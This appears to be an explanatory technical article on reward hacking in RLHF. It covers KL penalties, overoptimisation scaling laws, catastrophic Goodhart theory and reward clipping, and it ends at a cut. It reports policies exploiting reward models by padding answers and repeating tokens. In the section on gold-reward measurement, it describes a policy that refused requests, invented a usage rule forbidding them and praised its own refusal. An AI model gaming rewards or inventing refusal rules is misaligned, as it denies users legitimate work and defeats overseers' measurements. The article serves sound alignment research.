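# Reward clipping, reward thresholds and early stopping as limits on reward-model exploitation

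## How a policy exploits a reward model, and what a KL penalty does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. The language model in training is called the *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used this method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Much later research keeps the same pipeline: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers that people wrote, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning.

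A reward model only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning is good at finding its errors. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens (words or fragments of words) that a policy repeats because they raise the score. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that exploits its reward model can score well on new prompts too, but the score no longer tracks quality.

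Researchers therefore distinguish the *proxy reward*, which training optimises, from the *gold reward*, which stands for true quality in an experiment. The gold reward may come from human ratings, a much larger reward model or a held-out metric. *Reward-model exploitation*, also called over-optimisation or reward hacking, is a rise in proxy reward that comes with a fall in gold reward. The usual defence is a KL penalty, which subtracts more from the reward the further the policy moves from its starting point.

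### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a a score r(x, a) for the prompt x, and makes the chance that a person prefers a to b depend only on the gap between the two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The gap between two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the higher-scoring one. Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%.

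To fit such a model, Ouyang and colleagues took the SFT model, removed the last layer (which turns the network's internal state into a choice of next token) and trained the rest to output a single number. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over those pairs. Pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they kept each prompt's pairs together in one batch. In a test with five groups of labellers, their reward models predicted the preferences of people in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of people in the group left out 69.6% of the time. The models therefore got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong, although the labellers agreed with one another only about 73%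 of the time.

Two properties of this loss matter when limiting the score. First, it depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt does not change the loss, and the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. Labellers never compared responses to different prompts, so the data cannot settle whether a score of 2 for an answer about tax law is better than a score of 1 for a poem. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had done with human-written summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. This shift sets one constant for the whole dataset, but each prompt's offset still depends on what the network happened to learn. A cap at a score of 2 may therefore restrict the policy on one prompt and be out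 of reach on another. Subtracting the score of a comparison response to the same prompt removes the offset.

The second property is that widening an already wide gap between two scores barely lowers the loss. Increasing the gap from 3 to 6 raises the predicted preference from 95% to 99.8% and lowers the loss by less than 0.05. The comparisons therefore do little to determine how far apart the scores of a good answer and a very good one should be. But a reinforcement-learning algorithm that maximises the average score gives an increase from 3 to 6 three times the weight of an increase from 0 to 1.

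### How PPO and GRPO use the score

The policy produces a response token by token, and the reward model scores the whole response at the end. The training algorithm then makes responses that scored higher than expected more probable and the others less probable. Algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected score.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm in the InstructGPT pipeline, uses a *critic*, a network that predicts the reward still to come. Stiennon and colleagues initialised their critic with the reward model's weights and kept its parameters separate from the policy's, because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training. PPO also restrains each update by removing the incentive to move the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Engineers also call this clipping, but it is separate from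 reward clipping, which limits the scores, and a run can use either without the other.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses per prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Because all responses in a group share a prompt, subtracting the mean cancels the prompt's arbitrary offset. The division also gives a group whose scores hardly differ the same spread as a group whose scores differ widely. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used a variant without the division in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Neither version protects against exploitation. If one response scores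 high because of an error in the reward model, it lies above the group mean and the policy learns to produce more like it.

### The KL penalty and its ideal solution

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from which training started. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model found unlikely. With the penalty, training maximises

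E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the weight β sets the price of moving. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the score arrives once at the end of the response while the algorithm spreads the penalty over the tokens. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including it: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in its own training.

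This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the quantity inside the average is r − β log(π / π_ref), which equals −β log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))). Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when the policy equals π_opt. So the optimal policy, π_opt, is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference model towards high-reward responses, and treats PPO as a way to approximate the optimal policy.

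A constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels between the exponential and Z(x), so the optimal policy, like the reward model's loss, depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. The effect of these differences is exponential. At β = 0.2, scoring one point more than another response multiplies a response's relative probability by e^5, about 148, and scoring three points more multiplies it by e^15, about 3.3 million. Suppose the reference model produces an odd answer a million times less often than a sound one, and the reward model mistakenly scores the odd answer three points higher. The optimal policy then produces the odd answer more often than the sound one. A ceiling on the reward would limit how much the relative probability can change. The KL penalty alone limits this only through β, and a larger β also holds back good changes.

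*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* objects that a policy trained with a KL penalty still maximises a flawed proxy, because the penalty is equivalent to a constraint that keeps the policy in a small region within some KL distance of the reference model. How much harm this does depends on how quickly proxy and gold reward diverge as the distance grows, which has to be measured.

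### The gold-reward experiment

Stiennon and colleagues had already found that as they optimised a summarisation policy harder against a fixed reward model, the model's scores eventually became anti-correlated with human preferences. Human labels cost too much to trace the whole decline for many reward models, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

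"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the gold standard. The policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model after supervised fine-tuning, generated pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Of 100,000 such comparisons, 90,000 were used to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the rest were held out for validation. The policy was then optimised using only the proxy score, while both the proxy and gold scores were recorded.

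They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling does no training at all: it draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the initial policy has a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. The other way was PPO, with the KL penalty switched off in every experiment except the one that studied it. Both ways gave the same shape: gold reward rose, peaked and fell while proxy reward kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold reward followed

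best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

The fitted best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The fitted reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, so its decline is slower relative to the peak distance. The researchers noted that the reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

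KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing PPO with best-of-n, because PPO needs a much larger KL divergence for the same gain. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, and PPO reaches the higher peak gold reward.

Larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a could be held constant across all sizes, while b shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. A bigger reward model therefore gives much the same initial climb but a later, higher peak. More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped a lot, but making four passes over the same data did not help. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. In a comparison of only two sizes, the 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller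 one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better among the training pairs, the reward model may score longer answers higher in general, even when they are far longer than any it was trained on. Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. In the simplest case they considered, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, so selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise. If the noise is well-behaved, gold reward then rises more slowly than proxy reward, but it still rises.

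### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty in one set of runs where the policy and reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. Without the penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. With the heavier penalties, the divergence levelled off.

Gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same regardless of the size of the KL penalty. The penalty made the gold score settle earlier, and the researchers called its effect on gold reward "akin to early stopping". It also raised the *proxy* reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold, so they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

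On this evidence, a KL penalty determines where on the curve a run ends but does not raise the curve, so stopping a run without the penalty at the right step would work as well. Both methods require some measurement of gold reward, to choose either β or the stopping step.

Gao and colleagues had some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, a caveat that people who cite it often omit. PPO's limit on the size of updates also slows the growth of KL divergence, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why. The gold standard was itself a reward model, similar to the proxies, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people really want.

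Later work has repeatedly confirmed that gold reward rises and then falls, but has made the KL penalty's equivalence with early stopping less certain. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), used GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), repeated the design with open models and flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but significantly lowered the final gold reward. This would be expected if a strong penalty stops the policy before gold reward starts to fall, but some way short of its peak.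 Liu and colleagues used the language model gpt-oss-120b as their gold judge and tried four weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with one policy and one proxy judge. They saw the same reward hacking at all four.

The best evidence that a KL penalty does more than act as a form of early stopping comes from Ackermann and colleagues. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 model on general instructions and stopped the runs early based on win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer. Adding a KL penalty still raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the middle one and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because the researchers searched for its best weight and the unpenalised runs had no equivalent setting to tune. They also did not compare the runs at equal KL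 divergence, so the result does not contradict the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. Lambert does contradict it in his textbook. He writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, whereas Gao and colleagues found the same gold reward and a wider gap between proxy and gold reward.

Liu and colleagues also found that when the proxy was a judge that reasons before it scores, gold reward kept rising to the end of training. One policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage rule that forbade it, and append a note praising the refusal. The gold judge scored these responses highly. A gold reward that never falls can therefore mean that the policy is exploiting the gold measure as well as the proxy.

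Some developers now train without any KL penalty when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. With a learned reward model, removing the penalty leaves the policy freer to exploit the model's errors. Developers who keep the penalty can limit exploitation further in three ways. They can cap or squash the reward so that very high scores add little or nothing extra. They can train the policy to reach a set score instead of the highest possible one, ideally a score near the *proxy point*, beyond which further proxy reward lowers gold reward. They can also stop training when scores on a held-out evaluation start to fall.

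## What a bound on the reward changes in the optimal policy

A reward model's score normally has no upper limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, attributes this to the model's last layer, which is linear and can output any number. Whether a KL penalty can control such a reward depends on how rare very high scores are among the reference model's responses.

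### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as gold reward plus error and examines what happens when the error is *heavy-tailed*. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Wealth and financial returns behave this way. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

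Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean. Then for any target M, however high, and any KL budget ε, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. The proof constructs one. Pick a threshold t and a constant c smaller than t. Raise the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t, keep their proportions to one another, and scale the other responses down slightly to make room. The boosted responses all score more than t, so the average rises by roughly c or more. The KL cost is at most about

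(c/t) · log(1 / P(X > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises while the gain stays the same. With an exponential tail, P(X > t) = e^(−t), the logarithm equals t and the bound on the cost stays at c.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ and c is 10. When t is 1,000, the policy draws one response in a hundred from above the threshold, gains at least 10 points and has a KL divergence of about 0.15. When t is a million, it draws one response in 100,000 from above the threshold and still gains at least 10 points, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003.

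Kwa and colleagues prove that if the gold reward has a light tail, the policy's average gold reward must approach the reference model's as the KL divergence between them approaches zero, so the gold reward gains almost nothing. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This result does not assume that error and gold reward are independent.

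The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow large under an ordinary KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post on the same theorem, adds that these policies would be "difficult" to detect from their behaviour, since they match the reference model nearly all the time. The wording was "impossible" until after a reader objected that training would have to sample some of the enormous rewards, which would stand out as outliers.

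Kwa and colleagues demonstrated the failure with a hand-built heavy-tailed error. They trained the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia with PPO on a proxy reward, which was the score from a reward model, treated as the gold reward, plus an error term that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty automatically to hold the divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the policy filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The researchers did not use reward clipping, which they note would have prevented this.

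### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter one based on Pythia and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts from the chat model Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia scores looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but this matters less because training would not start from a model that outputs random tokens.

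Random samples provide little evidence about extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with the highest possible Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and Llama was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would reach a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. Keeping only the best of every 600,000 or so Llama responses would reach the same divergence and raise the average score far more.

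This makes the theorem less relevant in practice to reward models of this kind, though the evidence covers only two models and a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Heavy tails are more plausible when the reward does not come from a trained reward model. The online post mentions exploits of physics simulators that produce values thousands of times larger than normal, and raters using an unbounded scale whom a policy could manipulate into writing down an enormous number.

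If the tails are light, something else must explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. Independent, well-behaved noise cannot, as they had pointed out themselves. Under a KL penalty such noise does no harm, because the optimal policy's factor exp(proxy/β) splits into exp(gold/β) · exp(error/β), and the second part does not affect the distribution of gold reward. Kwa and colleagues therefore attribute the fall to dependence between error and quality, meaning that the responses the reward model overrates most are also bad ones.

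The paper gives an example in which the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of gold reward, yet optimisation still fails. Gold reward is normally distributed with variance 1. Responses with gold reward between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with variance 4, and all others have no error. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from the responses with error. The paper puts the limit of the average gold reward at 0, but working through the example gives 1, the top of the range for those responses. In either case, gold reward stops rising while proxy reward keeps increasing.

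Other theory also shows that the tail of the error does not by itself determine how much harm over-optimising does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, tied the harm to the tail of the error and separated a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, where it does damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and studied a case where the worst responses tend to have the largest errors. When only responses with proxy reward above m remain, average gold reward falls towards its minimum in proportion to 1/m^(b−1). A larger b means a lighter, though still heavy, tail, so a lighter tail makes the fall faster. A bound on the reward therefore serves both to rule out the heavy-tailed case and to weaken the incentive to seek out overrated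 responses when tails are light.

### The most a bounded reward can gain

Ruling out the heavy-tailed case takes two steps. Let every reward lie between a and b. The total variation distance (TV) between policy and reference model is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Moving a share of probability from one response to another raises the average reward by at most (b − a) times that share. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then caps the distance at √(KL/2). Together:

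E_policy[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ (b − a) · TV ≤ (b − a) · √(KL/2).

Mroueh derives the same bound for rewards between −M and M. At a KL divergence of 0.0003, where the heavy-tailed policy gained at least 10 points, a policy can gain at most about 0.06 if the reward has a range of 5. The largest possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

Mroueh also proves a bound of the same shape for unbounded rewards, provided their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². The gain is then at most √(2σ² · KL). If a reward model's scores are close to normal, clipping therefore improves on this guarantee only when the permitted range is narrower than 2σ. But clipping ensures by construction that its bound holds, whatever the tails of the original scores. Both results limit only the proxy reward, so a policy can satisfy either bound while its gold reward falls.

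The bound has to apply to each response's score, not to the average. Kwa and colleagues consider applying a bounded function to the *average* reward and find that this makes things worse. A few enormous scores can still raise the average enough to bring the function's output close to its maximum. The policy can then gain only by reducing the KL divergence, so every near-optimal policy is about as good as the reference model.

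### A ceiling applied to three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives a weak answer 50% of the time, a sound answer 49.99% of the time, and an exploit, a bad answer that the reward model greatly overrates, 0.01% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 2, 5 and 12, respectively. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Its probabilities with and without a reward ceiling of 5 are as follows.

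| | Weak answer | Sound answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 49.99% | 0.01% |
| β = 1, no ceiling | 3.9% | 78.8% | 17.3% |
| β = 0.5, no ceiling | 0.001% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| β = 1, ceiling of 5 | 4.7% | 95.2% | 0.02% |
| β = 0.5, ceiling of 5 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.02% |

Without the ceiling, halving β turns a fairly good policy into one that almost always produces the exploit, whereas with the ceiling it only removes more of the weak answers. The optimal policy changes the relative probability of two responses only if their rewards differ, and *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, derives the same rule. The ceiling gives the sound answer and the exploit the same reward, so the exploit stays 4,999 times rarer than the sound answer at every β.

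If the ceiling is too high, the exploit still takes over once β is small enough. With a ceiling of 8, the exploit scores three points more than the sound answer, and its share rises from 0.4% at β = 1 to 7.5% at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.25. A ceiling of 2 gives all three responses the same score, so training doesn't change the policy. Any ceiling above 2 and up to 5 keeps the exploit's share low, but a lower ceiling requires a smaller β to make the weak answers rare.

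If rewards lie between a and b, the optimal policy makes no response more than exp((b − a)/β) times as probable as it was under the reference model. The online post lists a bounded reward and a cap on such probability changes as two separate ways to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. With a KL penalty, bounding the reward also caps the probability changes, though the cap rises quickly as β falls.

### The limit as the KL penalty vanishes

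Let c be the ceiling. Before normalization, the optimal policy multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(c/β) if the response reaches the ceiling, and by exp(r/β) if it has a lower score r. The ratio of the second factor to the first is exp(−(c − r)/β), which goes to zero as β does. In this limit, the policy is the reference model *conditioned on reaching the ceiling*. It produces only responses that score at least c, in the same proportions as the reference model. If the reference model reaches the ceiling with probability p, this policy has a KL divergence of log(1/p). In the example, p is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.69. Without a ceiling, the limiting policy always produces the exploit, and its divergence is 9.2.

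The result is close to a *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor developed in 2016. A quantilizer samples from the top fraction p of a trusted distribution instead of picking the highest-scoring option. No response can become more than 1/p times as likely as it was under that distribution, so the damage would be limited even if an adversary chose the reward model's errors.

A second theoretical result quantifies this protection. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the average error of a reward model on a policy's own responses. The bound is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution times a coefficient that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. If the reward model was trained on the reference model's responses to the same prompts, the coefficient for the conditioned policy is 1/√p,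 which is about 1.4 in the example, compared with 100 for a policy that always produces the exploit. This argument needs no assumption about tails. A ceiling that the reference model often reaches keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

How good those responses are depends on the height of the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues also study optimisation as conditioning on a proxy reward above a threshold, which is what the capped optimum becomes. When the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold without limit brings average gold reward back to the reference model's level. They found a similar pattern in a simulation that drew N samples and kept the one with the highest proxy reward. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed error, gold reward rose at first and began to fall around N = 100 to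 1,000. With a ceiling, deciding how hard to optimise becomes a matter of deciding where to set the ceiling, and choosing well still requires some measurement of gold reward.

### What a ceiling cannot change

A ceiling gives every response that scores above it the same reward and doesn't change the ranking of the rest. An exploit that scores below the ceiling keeps its whole advantage over worse-scoring responses. If an exploit reaches the ceiling, it gets the same reward as sound answers that reach it, so how often the policy produces it depends on how common it was in the reference model. If the reference model in the example produced the exploit 10% of the time and the sound answer 40%, the conditioned policy would produce the exploit 20% of the time. Flattery and padding are more likely than strings of odd tokens to be common already, because many models produce them before any reinforcement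 learning.

Clipping is also weak on hard prompts, where a sound answer may score below the ceiling. If the sound answer scores 4 and the ceiling stays at 5, only the exploit reaches the ceiling, and it leads by one point. The exploit's share is still about 0.1% at β = 0.5, but it rises to 81% at β = 0.1 and approaches 100% as β approaches 0. Because a reward model's scores carry an arbitrary offset for each prompt, a fixed ceiling will create this situation on some prompts by accident.

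Strictly increasing transforms, such as a sigmoid, which maps any score to between 0 and 1, change less than a ceiling does. They preserve the ranking of responses, so without a KL penalty the optimal policy still always gives the highest-scoring response. With a penalty, they change how much the policy shifts probability toward higher-ranked responses. Suppose a sigmoid is applied to the three rewards, and β is chosen so that the sound answer's probability relative to the weak one rises by the same factor as it did with the raw rewards at β = 1. The exploit's probability relative to the sound answer then rises by a factor of 1.2, compared with about 1,100 under the raw rewards. But the exploit still ranks first, so a small enough β will again raise its relative probability by a large factor. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also a strictly increasing transform, and is the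 same as dividing β by that constant.

Bounds can also discard important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose very large gains and losses are real and matter greatly to its owner. If rewards are clipped, the agent has no reason to take the size of these gains and losses into account. They contrast this with Atari games, where researchers commonly clip changes in score to between −1 and 1 without apparent harm. A language model's reward lies between these cases. Among responses above the ceiling, the policy has no reason to prefer an excellent answer to an adequate one, which does little harm only if the reward model could not reliably tell them apart anyway.

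### Clipping the KL term instead of the reward

Some training code also clips the penalty. The code estimates the KL divergence by averaging the log ratio over sampled responses. A few extreme ratios can make this estimate very noisy, so engineers clip the log ratio to between −τ and τ. Tang and colleagues analyse this practice, assuming rewards between 0 and 1. Their bound on the estimation error contains a sampling term proportional to 1 + 2βτ, where the 1 is the width of the reward range. This term shrinks with more prompts and responses. Clipping also reduces the term, but it adds an error of β times the average amount clipped off, which more data does not remove.

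To balance the two, they recommend choosing the threshold by the fraction of ratios it clips, and clipping a smaller fraction as the sample grows. At 95% confidence with four responses per prompt, their formula clips about 14% of the ratios for 1,000 prompts and 4.4% for 10,000.

Clipping the reward weakens the incentive to exploit, while clipping the logarithm in the penalty strengthens it. For the same three responses, with β = 1 and no reward ceiling, a policy that always gives the exploit gets a reward of 12 and a penalty of 9.2, for a total of 2.8. A policy that always gives the sound answer gets a reward of 5 and a penalty of 0.7, for a total of 4.3. Clipping the logarithm at τ = 5 reduces the exploit's penalty to 5 and raises its total to 7, so it beats the sound answer. Adding a reward ceiling of 5 lowers the exploit's total to zero.

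## Hard reward clipping in dialogue and in step-by-step reasoning

Reward clipping is older than RLHF. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained one algorithm on 49 Atari games whose scores ran on very different scales. They clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which kept updates similar in size across games and let them use one learning rate for all of them. But clipping also removed the difference between large and small rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet worth 10 points and a ghost worth 200 each counted as 1.

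The game score was the real objective, so there was no reward model to exploit. Clipping was meant to stabilize training, and PPO implementers adopted it for the same reason. The critic adjusts in proportion to its prediction error, so if most rewards are near 1, a single reward of 50 can dominate an update. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues list reward clipping, usually to ±5 or ±10, among the details that PPO implementations add to the published algorithm.

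RLHF researchers adopted these practices. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. shifted their reward scores to a fixed average, and DeepSpeed-Chat, an open-source RLHF library, also clips the scores. Some later recipes clip scores to a moving range, such as the running mean plus or minus one standard deviation. Protection against exploitation became a reason for clipping only later.

### Three operations called clipping

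Reward clipping changes the score before the training algorithm uses it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, a study of dialogue models that learn to write longer answers, maximised

clip(r(x, y), −c, c) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)),

where the clip function replaces any score above c by c and any score below −c by −c. The KL charge stays outside the clip. If the code clipped the whole expression instead, a response whose total had already fallen to −c would cost nothing more for drifting further from the SFT model.

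PPO's ratio clipping, which discourages updates outside a narrow band, leaves the score alone. If ρ is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, and A is its advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

The band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε applies to one batch at a time. The next batch starts from the new policy, and an overrated response keeps its positive advantage, so its probability can rise again. At ε = 0.2, a response that stays within the band every time can become 95 times as probable over 25 batches.

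The band also lets tokens with a higher starting probability gain more in absolute terms, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. At ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 in one batch, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. They show that ratio clipping makes the policy's output more predictable, and that it provides no meaningful learning signal when the rewards are random.

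Clipping the log ratio in the KL term lowers the penalty for an exploit, as the example with three responses showed. Only reward clipping reduces the reward an overrated response can receive.

### Quality at equal length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested reward clipping against answers that get longer without getting better, which they call the most common exploit in practice. They trained a reward model, built from the open chat model Vicuna-7B, on 22,065 examples of human preference data. On held-out pairs, it agreed with people 86.8% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 39.3% when they had preferred the shorter one. A policy trained on this reward model can therefore gain a lot of reward by padding its answers.

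Measuring the damage is difficult because GPT-4, the judge in these experiments, also favours long answers. A plain win rate would count some of the padding as improvement. The researchers therefore recorded two numbers for each trained policy, its average response length and a win score:

50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / number of prompts.

GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with those of Vicuna-7B itself. It judged each pair in both orders to reduce its bias towards answers in one position. A policy with 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties would score 70, and a policy equal to Vicuna would score 50.

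For each training setting, the researchers then plotted the *Pareto front*, the set of policies for which no other policy had both a higher win score and shorter answers. One setting beats another if its front has a higher win score at the same length. This comparison detects only exploits that change answer length, but it works even if the judge has a length bias.

They varied five PPO settings: the learning rate, the KL weight β (0.0025 to 0.02), the clipping range ε for the probability ratio (0.1, 0.2 or 0.4), the reward limit c (2, 4 or none), and the number of responses sampled before each round of updates (32, 64 or 256). A full run had 702 updates.

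Without reward clipping, a narrower ratio band reduced the length exploit and raised the front by about 2.5 points. With reward clipping, bands of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2, so narrowing the band no longer helped consistently. The band has no effect when the policy samples 32 responses and uses them in a single update, because the ratio ρ then equals exactly 1. Larger samples made long answers more likely and lowered win scores near Vicuna's average length of 220 tokens. The researchers had expected larger samples to help, since later updates would use responses from an older policy that exploited the reward model less.

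A suitable reward limit raised the win score at lengths near Vicuna's. It also helped with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that replaces the critic with the reward of the policy's greedy response, which the policy produces by always choosing the most probable next token. But a limit of 1 hindered learning with ReMax because the policy could no longer gain from better responses. The researchers concluded that reward clipping needs careful tuning.

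A larger KL weight kept the answers from growing too long, but it also kept the policy close to Vicuna and lowered its win score. With reward clipping, the KL weight made little difference at lengths near Vicuna's, and surprisingly, some runs with a large weight improved. Both methods may have been limiting the same very high scores, which would explain why the KL penalty had less effect once rewards were clipped.

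These differences are small for a test of 300 prompts, where one policy's win score has a standard error of roughly 4 to 5 points. A front also includes policies that scored well by luck, along with the best ones. Drawing on many runs helps, but the reversal between ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.4 could still be noise.

A reward ceiling leaves length bias untouched below c. Chen, Zhu and colleagues preferred to repair the reward model itself. Their method, also called ODIN, gives it two outputs, trains one to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with length, and discards the length output before reinforcement learning. The remaining score had a correlation of −0.03 with length, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained on this score had a higher front than policies trained on the ordinary reward model, even though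 the ordinary runs included reward clipping, length penalties and a larger search over settings. They found they no longer needed reward clipping.

### When every reasoning step earns a reward

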